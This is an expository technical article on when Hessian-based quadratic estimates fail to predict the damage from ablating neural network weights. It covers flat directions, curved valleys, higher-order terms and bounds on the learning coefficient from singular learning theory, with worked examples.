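# When the Hessian predicts no damage: higher-order loss changes and the ablation of neural network weights

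## Predicting the effect of an ablation from curvature

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label for the image or a probability for each possible next word. Training changes the weights little by little to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over a set of data. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, and it is usually unclear what any one of them is for. Researchers can investigate this by ablation, which means removing a part of the network, running what remains, and measuring how much worse it does. Engineers also use ablation to find parts they can remove to save memory.

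Measuring every ablation takes a lot of computation. *CoCurve* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model with 8 billion weights and 768 removable units, for which measuring each pair of units once would have taken 294,528 runs. Many methods therefore estimate the damage from the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. The estimate is large if the loss curves steeply upward in the direction of the removal, and close to zero if the loss is flat in that direction. It takes little computation and is often accurate, but it can be near zero even for a removal that does a great deal of damage.

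### An ablation as a straight move

The N weights of a network, listed in a fixed order, form a vector θ, which is a point in an N-dimensional weight space. The trained weights are the point θ\*, and any change to them is a displacement from θ\*. Setting the kth weight to zero moves the point along the kth axis by the size of that weight.

Larger parts work the same way. Suppose that θ\* is a sum of vectors $c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m$, each with as many entries as the network has weights. Removing $c_i$ takes the network from θ\* to θ\* − $c_i$, and the displacement δ = −$c_i$ is the *ablation vector*. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits 24 weight matrices of a small language model into 38,912 pieces of this sort, plus a remainder for each matrix, and multiplies each piece by a mask between 0 and 1. A mask of 0 removes the piece, a mask of 1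 leaves it unchanged, and a value in between removes a fraction of it. Lowering one piece's mask from 1 to 0 therefore moves the weights along the straight line from θ\* to θ\* − $c_i$.

The experimenter cannot choose the length of that line, because ablation sets the weight to zero. A weight of 3 must move 3 units, however the loss changes along the way.

### The quadratic prediction

Before estimating damage one has to decide what counts as damage. The training loss is the obvious candidate, but Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out two problems with it. A changed network can have the same average training loss as the original and yet compute a different function, with new mistakes in place of the old ones. And training often stops before the loss has reached a minimum, so that some removals actually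 lower it. Their remedy is to compare the changed network with the original network instead of with the correct answers. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the vector of outputs on input x, the *behavioural loss* over n inputs is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta^*}(x)\rVert^2 .$$

This loss is zero at θ\* and never negative, so θ\* is a global minimum however well or badly the network performs its task. For language models, whose outputs are probabilities, the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original probabilities p to the new ones q, $\sum p\log(p/q)$, averaged over the data. It is also zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise.

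The estimate comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by means of its derivatives there:

$$L(\theta^*+\delta) = L(\theta^*) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{(third and higher orders in } \delta).$$

Here g is the gradient, the vector of first derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian measures curvature. For a unit vector v, $v^\top H v$ is the second derivative of the loss along v.

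The first term on the right is zero by construction. So is the second, and differentiating the behavioural loss shows why. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual outputs with respect to the weights. Then

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_x J(x)^\top\big(f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta^*}(x)\big),$$

and at θ\* the bracket vanishes for every input. Gong and colleagues make the same observation about the KL divergence, and note that it does not depend on training having converged. What remains is the curvature term. A second differentiation, by the product rule, gives

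$$H = \frac{2}{n}\sum_x J(x)^\top J(x) \;+\; \frac{2}{n}\sum_x\sum_k \big(f_{\theta,k}(x)-f_{\theta^*,k}(x)\big)\,\nabla^2 f_{\theta,k}(x),$$

where k runs over the outputs. The second sum contains the same vanishing difference, so at θ\* only the first survives: the Hessian is an average of products of output gradients. (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues print it without the factor 2, which would be right for a loss with a half in front.) With the KL divergence the formula is almost the same. J then holds the gradients of the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, and the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ stands between $J^\top$ and J, with no factor 2.

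The first sum is called the Gauss–Newton matrix. For an ordinary training loss, it is only part of the Hessian, but Kühn and Rosenow (2026) note in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* that it is the whole Hessian of a loss whose targets are the network's own outputs. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual training loss of language models, the Gauss–Newton matrix also equals the Fisher information matrix up to a constant factor. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) identify the Fisher information matrix as the Hessian of the KL divergence.

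Putting H back into the expansion gives the *quadratic prediction* for an ablation:

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \lVert J(x)\,\delta\rVert^2 .$$

The vector $J(x)\delta$ is the change in the outputs that the ablation would cause if the outputs were linear in the weights. So the prediction is the behavioural loss of a linearised network. It is zero exactly when the outputs have no first-order change along $\delta$ on any input in the data.

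The prediction is exact in the following example of a network with two weights. Let the output be $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with trained weights $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 1$. The data are four inputs, which combine $x_1 = \pm 0.1$ and $x_2 = \pm 2$ in every possible way. The output gradient on each input is $(x_1, x_2)$. The squares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ average 0.01 and 4, and $x_1x_2$ averages zero, so H is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.02 and 8. Ablating $w_1$ is the move δ = (−3, 0), and the predicted increase in loss is ½ × 0.02 × 9 = 0.09. This matches the actual increase, because every output changes by 0.3 in one direction or the other, and 0.3² = 0.09. Ablating $w_2$ is the move δ = (0, −1), and the predicted increase is ½ × 8 × 1 = 4. This is also the actual increase, because every output changes by 2.

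Ranking the two weights by size would have led to removing the wrong one. A prediction of zero can also be correct. If $x_1$ had been zero in all four inputs, the curvature along $w_1$ would have been zero, and removing $w_1$ would have changed nothing. The predictions are exact because this output is linear in the weights, so the expansion stops at second order. A network with several layers multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next and passes the results through nonlinear functions, so its expansion continues past second order.

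### From Optimal Brain Damage to language models

Le Cun, Denker and Solla introduced this estimate in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989) to shrink a network that read handwritten zip code digits. They made three approximations to the change in training loss. They assumed that training had converged, which removes the gradient term; they dropped all terms beyond second order; and they kept only the diagonal of the Hessian, because even for about 2,600 weights the full matrix had some 6.5 million entries. The predicted change in loss from deleting a weight $u_k$, which they called its saliency, is then $\tfrac12 h_{kk}u_k^2$, the quadratic prediction for a move along a single axis.

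Optimal Brain Damage also tested this prediction by deleting weights in order of saliency and comparing the measured loss with the sum of the saliencies. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the network, after which the measured loss rose above the predicted one. The paper gives two reasons for the gap. First, the sum of saliencies leaves out the Hessian's off-diagonal entries, which the full quadratic form includes. (If the inputs of the two-weight network were always equal and both weights were 1, removing both would raise the loss four times as much as removing one, while the diagonal sum would predict only twice as much.) Second, terms beyond the quadratic matter more when the deleted weights are larger. The paper's curves do not separate the two effects, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

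Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the full Hessian, H, after finding strong off-diagonal entries in every problem they examined. They derived the product formula for H by neglecting the difference between outputs and targets. This approximation is exact for the behavioural loss. H is normally degenerate, meaning it has directions of zero curvature, and their method has to invert it, so they added a small constant to its diagonal. They noted that this constant also penalises large changes to the weights, which makes it safer to ignore the higher-order terms.

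The estimate is still widely used in pruning, the removal of weights to save memory and time. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the second-order term for convolutional networks and transformers without first approximating the Hessian and, like earlier work, ignores the higher orders. Gong and colleagues prune language models of 3 to 70 billion weights using the curvature of the KL divergence, but they take more account of how far an ablation moves the network. They replace the derivative for each unit with the measured change in the logits when only that unit is removed, and they choose between candidate prunings by measuring the divergence on separate data.

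Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, relies on the same expansion. *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (2025) describes how to use approximate Hessians to round a language model's weights while keeping the KL divergence small. In *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization*, Toftrup, Federici and colleagues (2026) expand the divergence in terms of a layer's outputs instead of its weights, to also account for the error from rounding the activations. Rounding to the nearest value shifts a weight by at most half a grid step, unless the weight lies outside the grid, whereas ablation moves even the largest weight all the way to zero.

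In interpretability research, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025) split a language model's weight matrices into components, ranked them by curvature using an approximation to the Fisher matrix, and removed those with the lowest curvature. The edited model kept its logical reasoning but lost most of its ability to recite memorised text and about a third of its arithmetic ability. The removed components therefore affected the model's behaviour, even though their curvature was low when averaged over a broad set of text.

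### The argument from flat directions

All of these estimates are reliable only if the weights move a short enough distance. According to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), the perturbation must be small, and the Hessian must stay constant along it. In *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) also stress keeping each pruning step local. Still, local estimates often work better than one would expect. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) used gradients at the trained weights to find directions that each matter for only some inputs. In a small network that squares its inputs, moving the weights a long way along one of these directions still changed the associated outputs far more than the others. The researchers suspected, however, that some directions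 would be too irregular for any local method.

One would look for such trouble in flat directions, where the curvature used in the quadratic prediction is close to zero. The argument has four premises, and the last is meant to follow from the other three.

1. Trained networks have flat directions, in which the curvature at the trained weights is zero or nearly zero. This much is well supported. In a network of 410,880 weights that classifies small photographs, Kühn and Rosenow traced the high curvature to about 900 directions, with nearly all the rest close to flat.

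2. Along some flat directions the outputs do change, only at higher order. Suppose that a move of length t has no first-order effect on the outputs but changes them by $\tfrac12t^2q(x)$. The behavioural loss squares this change, and so it grows as $\tfrac14t^4$ times the average of $\lVert q(x)\rVert^2$, with no quadratic term and no cubic one either. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues mention fourth-order growth as something that could happen. It is easy to build a network in which it does, but that does not tell us whether training produces such networks.

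3. Ablations move the weights far along those directions. Distance matters much more here than in a curved direction: a move ten times as long does a hundred times the damage if the loss is quadratic, and ten thousand times the damage if it is quartic. A fourth-order term that is invisible at the scale of a training step could therefore dominate at the scale of an ablation.

4. So the quadratic prediction is near zero while the measured damage is large. For this to follow, the ablation vector has to lie almost wholly in flat directions, and the higher-order terms must not be too weak for the distance it covers. If a sizeable part of the vector lies in curved directions, the prediction will be too low but it will not be near zero, and someone reading it would at least know that the part does something.

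## Three kinds of flat direction

Zero curvature at the trained weights describes the loss only very close to them. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, found that the Hessians of neural networks are degenerate and suggested that so much degeneracy might mean flat regions on a global scale. Some flat directions do stay flat far from the trained weights, but a long straight move along others raises the loss.

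A flat direction is *free* if a straight move of any length along it leaves the outputs on the data unchanged. It belongs to a *curved valley* if it is tangent to a bending curve of equivalent weights, which all give the same outputs. A straight move along it leaves the curve and changes the outputs. It is a *higher-order direction* if no curve of equivalent weights is tangent to it, and the outputs change too slowly at first to affect the Hessian.

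The use of the word "flat" varies. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) uses it mainly for directions tangent to a set of constant loss, which covers free directions and curved valleys. Arjevani proves that all of these directions have zero curvature at a minimum of the loss. The converse is false, because higher-order directions also have zero curvature but are not tangent to such a set.

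### Why the next term is quartic

Let v be a flat direction and let φ(t) = L(θ\* + tv) be the behavioural loss along it. The value, slope and curvature of φ at t = 0 are all zero, so

$$\varphi(t) = c_3t^3 + c_4t^4 + \dots$$

If $c_3$ were nonzero, the loss would be negative for small t of the opposite sign, because close to zero the cubic term outweighs the higher-order terms. The behavioural loss is never negative, so $c_3 = 0$ and the next possible term is quartic.

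The same reasoning works at any minimum. *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (2016) includes it in a third-order necessary condition for a minimum. *Complexity aspects of local minima and related notions* (2020) explains that if the cubic term is nonzero along a direction of zero curvature, the loss decreases along that direction or its opposite. If training has not reached a minimum, the cubic term can be nonzero along such directions, and the directions need not even form a subspace. Arjevani's example is the saddle ξ² − ζ², which is constant along the lines ξ = ζ and ξ = −ζ, although the sum of those two directions lies along the ξ axis, where the curvature is positive. At a minimum the curvature is never negative, so sums of flat directions are also flat.

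The size of the quartic term follows from the outputs. Along v they change by

$$f_{\theta^*+tv}(x) - f_{\theta^*}(x) = t\,J(x)v + \tfrac12t^2q(x) + \tfrac16t^3r(x) + \dots,$$

where q(x) and r(x) are the second and third derivatives of the outputs along v. In a flat direction the first term vanishes on all the data, and squaring the second gives the fourth-order growth already described. Its coefficient is one quarter of the mean squared second directional derivative of the outputs, so calculating it takes second derivatives of the network, not fourth derivatives of the loss. With the KL divergence, q(x) is the second derivative of the logits, and the coefficient is one eighth of the variance of its entries under the model's own probabilities, averaged over the data.

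If q(x) is also zero on every input, the loss starts at sixth order, with coefficient one thirty-sixth of the mean of $\lVert r(x)\rVert^2$. The lowest power in the loss is always even. A small network from *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives an example of sixth-order growth. It has one input x and output $b\,a^rx^r$, which is $b\,a^2x^2$ when r = 2. If both weights start at zero and increase by t, the output becomes t³x² and the loss grows as t⁶.

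### Free directions

The simplest free direction, already seen in the two-weight network, is an input weight on a feature that is zero throughout the data. Such a weight can take any value without changing the loss on that data.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more general source of flat directions. If two hidden units have equal activations on every input and outgoing weights of 2 and 3, the output depends only on the sum of the weights, so raising one by t and lowering the other by t changes nothing, however large t is. For a whole layer, suppose a weight matrix W multiplies the activation vector h(x), and some fixed combination c·h(x) is zero on all the data. Adding $t\,uc^\top$ to W, for any vector u, then leaves Wh(x) unchanged. Later layers receive the same inputs, so their nonlinearities don't matter. Each such dependence gives as many free directions as the next layer has units,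 and any combination of these directions is also free.

These directions are flat only on the data used to test them. Moving the weights along them could change the output for an input on which the two hidden units take different values. Bushnaq and colleagues add that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, pushes the unused part of W towards zero. If it succeeds, an ablation has little left to remove there and so can do little damage.

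Nonlinearities can also make a direction flat over a limited range. Arjevani studies a three-layer network that separates points drawn from two clusters, centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Its activation function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In one family of optimal weights, the first layer computes s = x₁ + x₂ and −s, so at most one of its two units is active at a time. A unit in the second layer then receives ReLU(s) − a·ReLU(−s). If a is positive, this input is negative whenever s is negative, and the second ReLU turns it into zero, so the size of a has no effect. Ablating the weight −a moves it to zero, the edge of the flat range, without changing the loss. A positive weight in its place would change the output.

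### Curved valleys

Let a network multiply its input by b and then by a, and suppose that the input is always 1 or −1 and the trained weights are a = b = 1. The behavioural loss is

$$L(a,b) = (ab-1)^2.$$

All weights with ab = 1 are equivalent, and they form a hyperbola. Every entry of the Hessian at (1, 1) is 2, so the curvature is positive along (1, 1) and zero along (1, −1), the tangent to the hyperbola at that point. Moving straight along that tangent to (1 + t, 1 − t) changes ab by (1 + t)(1 − t) − 1 = −t², so the loss is exactly t⁴. At t = 1 the weights are (2, 0), the prediction is 0 and the loss is 1.

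It would have cost nothing to raise a to 2 while lowering b only to ½. The damage comes from following the tangent where the valley turns. To see the turn in the expansion, write a = 1 + p + q and b = 1 + p − q, so that q measures distance along the tangent and p measures distance across it. To leading order the loss is

$$4p^2 - 4pq^2 + q^4 = (2p-q^2)^2.$$

The cubic term −4pq² vanishes on the tangent, where p = 0. Off the tangent it lowers the loss, and at p = q²/2 it cancels the quartic term. An ablation keeps p at zero, so the loss rises by the full q⁴.

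Kühn and Rosenow illustrate the same thing with the loss (x² + y² − 1)², whose minima form a ring. A step ε along the tangent from (1, 0) raises this loss by ε⁴. They also point out that the tangential direction is flat only at the minima. At (x, 0) with x greater than 1, the radial slope gives it positive curvature. A symmetry of the network therefore guarantees zero curvature in a training loss only where the gradient vanishes. The behavioural loss always has zero gradient at the trained weights, so directions along symmetries of the network's outputs are always flat there.

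How sharply the valley bends at the trained weights depends on where in the valley training stops. From any point (a, 1/a) on the hyperbola, a tangent move that raises the first weight by a fraction t and lowers the second by the same fraction raises the loss by t⁴. The move's length is $t\sqrt{a^2+1/a^2}$, which is smallest at a = 1. A tangent move of length 1 therefore raises the loss by ¼ from (1, 1) but only about 0.0001 from (10, 0.1). *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) recounts a known result that in linear networks, the imbalance between layers stays constant under gradient flow, an idealised training with infinitely small steps. Here the imbalance is a² − b². Training that starts from small weights keeps it small and ends near the balanced point, where the valley bends most sharply.

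The same calculation works for matrices. A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, and inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the product unchanged. If the matrix varies continuously, the weights trace a curve of equivalent networks, as *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) uses in a proof about conserved quantities. With the matrix $e^{\alpha A}$, the curve passes through $(e^{\alpha A}W_1,\ W_2e^{-\alpha A})$, and Kühn and Rosenow give its tangent at α = 0 as (AW₁, −W₂A). A straight move of size α along the tangent changes the product to

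$$W_2(1-\alpha A)(1+\alpha A)W_1 = W_2W_1 - \alpha^2W_2A^2W_1.$$

The terms linear in α cancel, and the behavioural loss is exactly α⁴ times the mean of $\lVert W_2A^2W_1x\rVert^2$. If A² = 0, the loss is zero at any distance. In that case $e^{\alpha A}$ is 1 + αA, so the curve of equivalent weights is a straight line.

What a long move does to the network depends a good deal on A. With two hidden units, the possibilities include the following.

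| Symmetry | A | A² | Product of the layers after a straight move of size α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of the first unit | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | A | the first unit's contribution shrinks by the factor 1 − α² |
| Rotation | $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$ | −I | (1 + α²)W₂W₁ |
| Hyperbolic rotation | $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ | I | (1 − α²)W₂W₁ |
| Shear | $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | 0 | unchanged |

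At α = 1, the rotation doubles the output and the hyperbolic rotation reduces it to zero. The shear direction is half the sum of those two directions, yet it does no damage. So an experimenter who tests basis directions one by one and finds them all damaging cannot conclude that their combinations are damaging too.

Kühn and Rosenow build their own basis from the singular vectors of the two matrices. For N hidden units it consists of the N² matrices $A = vu^\top$, where u is a left singular vector of W₁ and v a right singular vector of W₂. Then A² = (u·v)A, so the damage depends on how closely u and v align. If the layers are balanced, meaning that $W_1W_1^\top = W_2^\top W_2$, the same vectors can be chosen for both layers. In that basis u·v is 1 for N of the N² directions and 0 for the rest, which are harmless at any distance. In a wide balanced linear network, most directions in such a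 basis are therefore harmless, even though all of them come from continuous symmetries. How far such symmetries hold in trained nonlinear networks is an empirical question.

### Higher-order directions

Suppose that two parts of a network can each do the same job. Let a and b say how much of each part is present, from 0 to 1, and let the output be

$$f = 1-(1-a)(1-b).$$

At a = b = 1, the output is 1 and the loss, (1 − a)²(1 − b)², is 0. Removing either part alone changes neither value, but removing both lowers the output to 0 and raises the loss to 1. The first derivatives of the output, 1 − b and 1 − a, are both zero at (1, 1), so the Hessian of the loss is the zero matrix and the quadratic prediction is 0 for all three ablations. Removing a fraction t of both parts raises the loss by t⁴, which is only 1/16 when t = 1/2.

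The quadratic prediction misses the damage here because either part suffices, so a small reduction in one has no effect while the other is intact. Redundancy alone would not cause this. If each part supplied half of the output, so that f = (a + b)/2, the quadratic prediction would be exact, at ¼ for removing one part and 1 for removing both.

Changing a or b alone leaves the loss unchanged, but changing both raises it. Arjevani makes the general point that directions tangent to a set of constant loss form a cone, so they can be scaled but not necessarily added. The directions of zero curvature at a minimum do form a subspace, so the sum of any two also has zero curvature. The Hessian therefore cannot distinguish the combined move from the two harmless ones.

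In the valley ab = 1, by contrast, a small correction can save a flat move. For a move tv, one looks for a correction t²w whose first-order effect cancels the second-order change in the outputs:

$$J(x)w + \tfrac12q(x) = 0 \quad\text{for every input } x.$$

In the valley, w = (½, ½) solves the equation. The corrected move gives ab = 1 + t⁴/4, so the loss falls from t⁴ to t⁸/16. With the redundant parts, J is zero, so no correction has a first-order effect and the quartic damage remains. The equivalent weights near (1, 1) form a cross from the lines a = 1 and b = 1, and no curve within the cross leaves its centre diagonally. In general, if the equation has no solution for a flat direction v, no smooth curve of equivalent weights has v as its tangent.

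Another test does not need second derivatives at the trained weights. It compares the rank of the stacked matrices J(x) for all the inputs at θ\* with their rank at nearby weights. If the rank is the same throughout a neighbourhood, the constant rank theorem gives new coordinates in which the outputs depend on only some of the coordinates. Every flat direction is then free or tangent to a curved valley. Graziani uses this theorem for networks whose outputs are polynomials. In the valley ab = 1, the rank is 1 at every point. In the example with the redundant parts, it is 0 at (1, 1) and 1 at almost all points around it.

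A drop in rank allows higher-order directions but does not guarantee them. A network with the two outputs a and ab has rank 1 at a = b = 0 and rank 2 at almost all nearby weights. Its only flat direction there is b, and changing b while a stays at zero leaves both outputs at zero. Under the conditions of Graziani's theorem, a drop in rank lowers the learning coefficient, the exponent that governs how the volume of low-loss weights shrinks. This coefficient describes a broader property than the flatness of a single direction.

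In a layered network, such a direction can arise from the gradients passed back to a layer. Bushnaq and colleagues compare these gradients with the activations passed forward. Linear dependence among the activations always produces free directions, because moving along them leaves the inputs to later layers unchanged. Linear dependence among the gradients also produces zero curvature, but the inputs to the next layer do change. The outputs stay constant only to first order, and higher-order terms may alter them for larger weight changes.

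Changing coordinates to straighten a curved valley does not help with an ablation, because the ablation subtracts weights along a straight path in the original coordinates, and that path is curved in the new ones. For a given ablation, whether the loss stays constant along the straight path therefore matters more than whether the direction is a curved valley or a higher-order direction.

### When the prediction is far too high

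The quadratic prediction can also overestimate the loss. Scaling all the weights in a path of L linear layers by 1 − t changes the path's output from f(x) to (1 − t)ᴸf(x). To first order, the output falls by Lt·f(x), so the predicted loss is L²t² times the mean of $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$. Ablating the whole path corresponds to t = 1, where the output is zero and the true loss is the mean of $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$. The prediction is therefore L² times the true loss.

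In a path of ten layers with outputs of size 1, removing 1% of every weight gives a predicted loss of 0.01 and an actual loss of about 0.009. At 10%, the predicted loss is 1 and the actual loss is 0.42. At 100%, they are 100 and 1. The prediction is too high because the linearised network's output keeps falling at its initial rate, while the real network's output falls more slowly as it approaches zero.

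ReLU networks without biases behave in the same way. Scaling their weights by a positive factor does not change which units are active, so it multiplies the output by the Lth power of that factor. *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) proposes the quadratic form in the prediction, in which the Fisher matrix is multiplied on both sides by the weight vector, as a measure of a network's capacity and calls it the Fisher–Rao norm. As an estimate of how much the loss would increase if the network were deleted, it grows with the square of the depth even if the output stays the same.

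If an ablation covers only k of the L layers in a linear path, the prediction is too high by a factor of k², so it is exact for a single layer.

The same error occurs when removing a single unit. Suppose a hidden ReLU unit without a bias contributes $u\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$ to the output. Setting its outgoing weights $u$ to zero removes the contribution, and the quadratic prediction is exact. Setting both $u$ and $w$ to zero gives the same outputs, but the predicted increase in loss is four times as large. The quadratic prediction depends on the displacement in weight space, so it can differ between two displacements that have the same effect on the outputs.

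### Which ablations move along flat directions

An ablation vector δ is flat if J(x)δ is zero on every input. When the ablation removes several parts, J(x)δ is the sum of their first-order effects. If δ is flat, either each of these effects is zero or they cancel.

A weight on a dead feature has no first-order effect on the loss, nor does either of two redundant parts, and removing any one of these alone does no damage. The direction that removes both redundant parts is flat for the same reason, but removing both does full damage. Setting weights to zero can therefore move a network along a direction in which the loss changes only through higher-order terms.

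Setting weights to zero is less likely to follow the flat direction in the curved valley ab = 1. At (1, 1), that direction is (1, −1), which raises one weight while lowering the other, and setting weights to zero only shrinks them. Removing a is the move (−1, 0), for which the predicted and true losses are both 1. Removing both weights is the move (−1, −1), along the steepest direction, with a predicted loss of 4. A method can follow the flat direction if it splits the weights into parameter components, which are vectors that add up to the trained weights. For example, (1, 1) can be written as (2, 0) + (−1, 1). Removing the second component leaves (2, 0), with a predicted loss of 0 and a true loss of 1.

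A network can have many flat directions even when no single-weight direction is flat. In another of Arjevani's examples, a three-layer ReLU network with d inputs and d units in each hidden layer learns to add up the positive parts of its inputs. Its first matrix is the identity, its last is a row of ones, and its middle matrix can have any positive entries as long as each column sums to 1. At least d(d + 2) of the 2d² + 3d + 1 directions in weight space are flat, which is roughly half of them when d is large. Many of these directions move weight from one entry of a column to another, which leaves the output unchanged as long as the entries stay positive. Ablating one entry of size m instead lowers the column's sum, which changes the output by m times the positive part of one input. The quadratic prediction for this ablation is exact.

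Setting weights to zero can still follow the tangent of a valley if the first-order effects on the output cancel. Let the output be ab + cd, with a = b = d = 1 and c = −2, so that it equals −1. Removing a, b and d has first-order effects of −1, −1 and +2, which sum to zero, so the predicted loss is also zero. The true output goes from −1 to 0, giving a loss of 1. With a single output and a fixed input, only one sum has to be zero. With many outputs and varied inputs, the effects must cancel for every output on every input. If they cancel only partly, the prediction will be too low but not zero.

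## What singular learning theory says about flat directions

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, describes a flat minimum by volume rather than by how the loss changes along one direction. The measurements are how much of the weight space around the minimum has a loss below a small tolerance, and how fast that region shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero.

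Singular learning theory takes its name from the distinction between regular and singular models, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) sets out for neural networks. A statistical model is *regular* if different weights always give different output distributions and the Fisher matrix has full rank everywhere, and *singular* otherwise. Neural networks are singular because swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes the point in weight space but not the function. Where the Fisher matrix loses rank, the behavioural loss has flat directions, which is normal in a singular model.

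### Low-loss volume and the learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in a small ball around a minimum θ\* whose loss exceeds L(θ\*) by less than ε. Watanabe showed that if the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, then for small ε

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient* at θ\*, and the whole number m is its *multiplicity*. The global learning coefficient is defined the same way, but at a global minimum and over the whole weight space instead of a ball.

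With a single weight and the loss w², the loss is below ε when |w| is below ε^{1/2}. The volume is the length of that interval, 2ε^{1/2}, so λ = 1/2. With the loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^{1/4}, so λ = 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by only a factor of 10. A lower coefficient therefore means that the low-loss volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. In general, the loss w^{2k} has λ = 1/(2k), and a weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ.

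When the loss is a sum of functions of separate weights, their coefficients add, so an ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2. When the loss is a product of such functions, λ is the smallest of their coefficients, and m is the number of factors that have that smallest value. For example, Lau and colleagues use the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$, whose factors have coefficients 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4. Watanabe handles a general analytic loss by finding coordinates in which it is locally a product of even powers, then correcting for how the new coordinates stretch volumes. Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem from algebraic geometry, guarantees that such coordinates exist.

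The coefficient matters in Bayesian statistics because of the free energy. Let $L_n$ be the average negative log-likelihood on n data points and φ the prior density. The free energy is

$$F_n = -\log\int e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta = nL_n(\theta^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{bounded terms}.$$

The posterior probability of a region of weight space is proportional to $e^{-F_n}$, where the integral defining $F_n$ is taken over that region. If two regions fit equally well and their coefficients differ by 1/2, the odds in favour of the region with the lower coefficient grow as √n. If one region fits better, the term proportional to n eventually outweighs any difference in coefficients, and the posterior favours that region.

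The older Laplace approximation replaces λ with d/2 and adds half the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. As Lau and colleagues point out, a single flat direction makes that determinant zero and its logarithm undefined.

### Bounds from the rank of the Hessian

Suppose the Hessian has rank r. If the loss were only a sum of r squares, λ would be r/2. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that this equality fails when the loss is quartic in some directions or when the zero-loss weights form a shape such as a cross, and that r/2 is then only a lower bound on λ. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved this lower bound for every local minimum of an analytic loss.

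Their proof uses the *splitting lemma*. Near a minimum there are coordinates u, of which there are r, and v, of which there are d − r, such that

$$L = L(\theta^*) + \lVert u\rVert^2 + R(v).$$

The remainder R is never negative, and at v = 0 its value, gradient and Hessian are all zero. Switching to these coordinates multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which can change c but not λ or m.

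R is never negative, so the loss is less than ε above its minimum only where ‖u‖² < ε. The volume of that region is proportional to ε^{r/2}, so λ is at least r/2.

An upper bound follows from the absence of a cubic term. R has none, for the same reason that the behavioural loss has none along a flat direction, so R(v) ≤ C‖v‖⁴ for some constant C. The excess loss is then below ε wherever ‖u‖² < ε/2 and ‖v‖⁴ < ε/(2C). That region has a volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{r/2}\varepsilon^{(d-r)/4}$, and therefore

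$$\frac r2 \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \frac{d+r}4 .$$

The splitting also shows when λ equals its lower bound, r/2. Since u and v are separate, λ is r/2 plus the learning coefficient of R, which is zero only if R is zero throughout a neighbourhood of the minimum. In that case, every flat direction is free or tangent to a curved valley. Otherwise, the zeros of R form a set of lower dimension, and some flat directions are not tangent to it. So λ exceeds r/2 exactly when the minimum has higher-order directions.

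The upper bound also appears in Graziani, but with a different meaning for d. Graziani's theorem covers fully connected networks with polynomial activations, and its d is the number of weights minus the dimension of the network's symmetry group, which makes the bound tighter. But the theorem requires the weights to lie in the interior of the allowed region and be "full", which roughly excludes weights at which the network degenerates into a smaller architecture. The proof relies on an older result by Lin, which holds for any sum of squares of analytic functions and, like the derivation above, counts all the weights.

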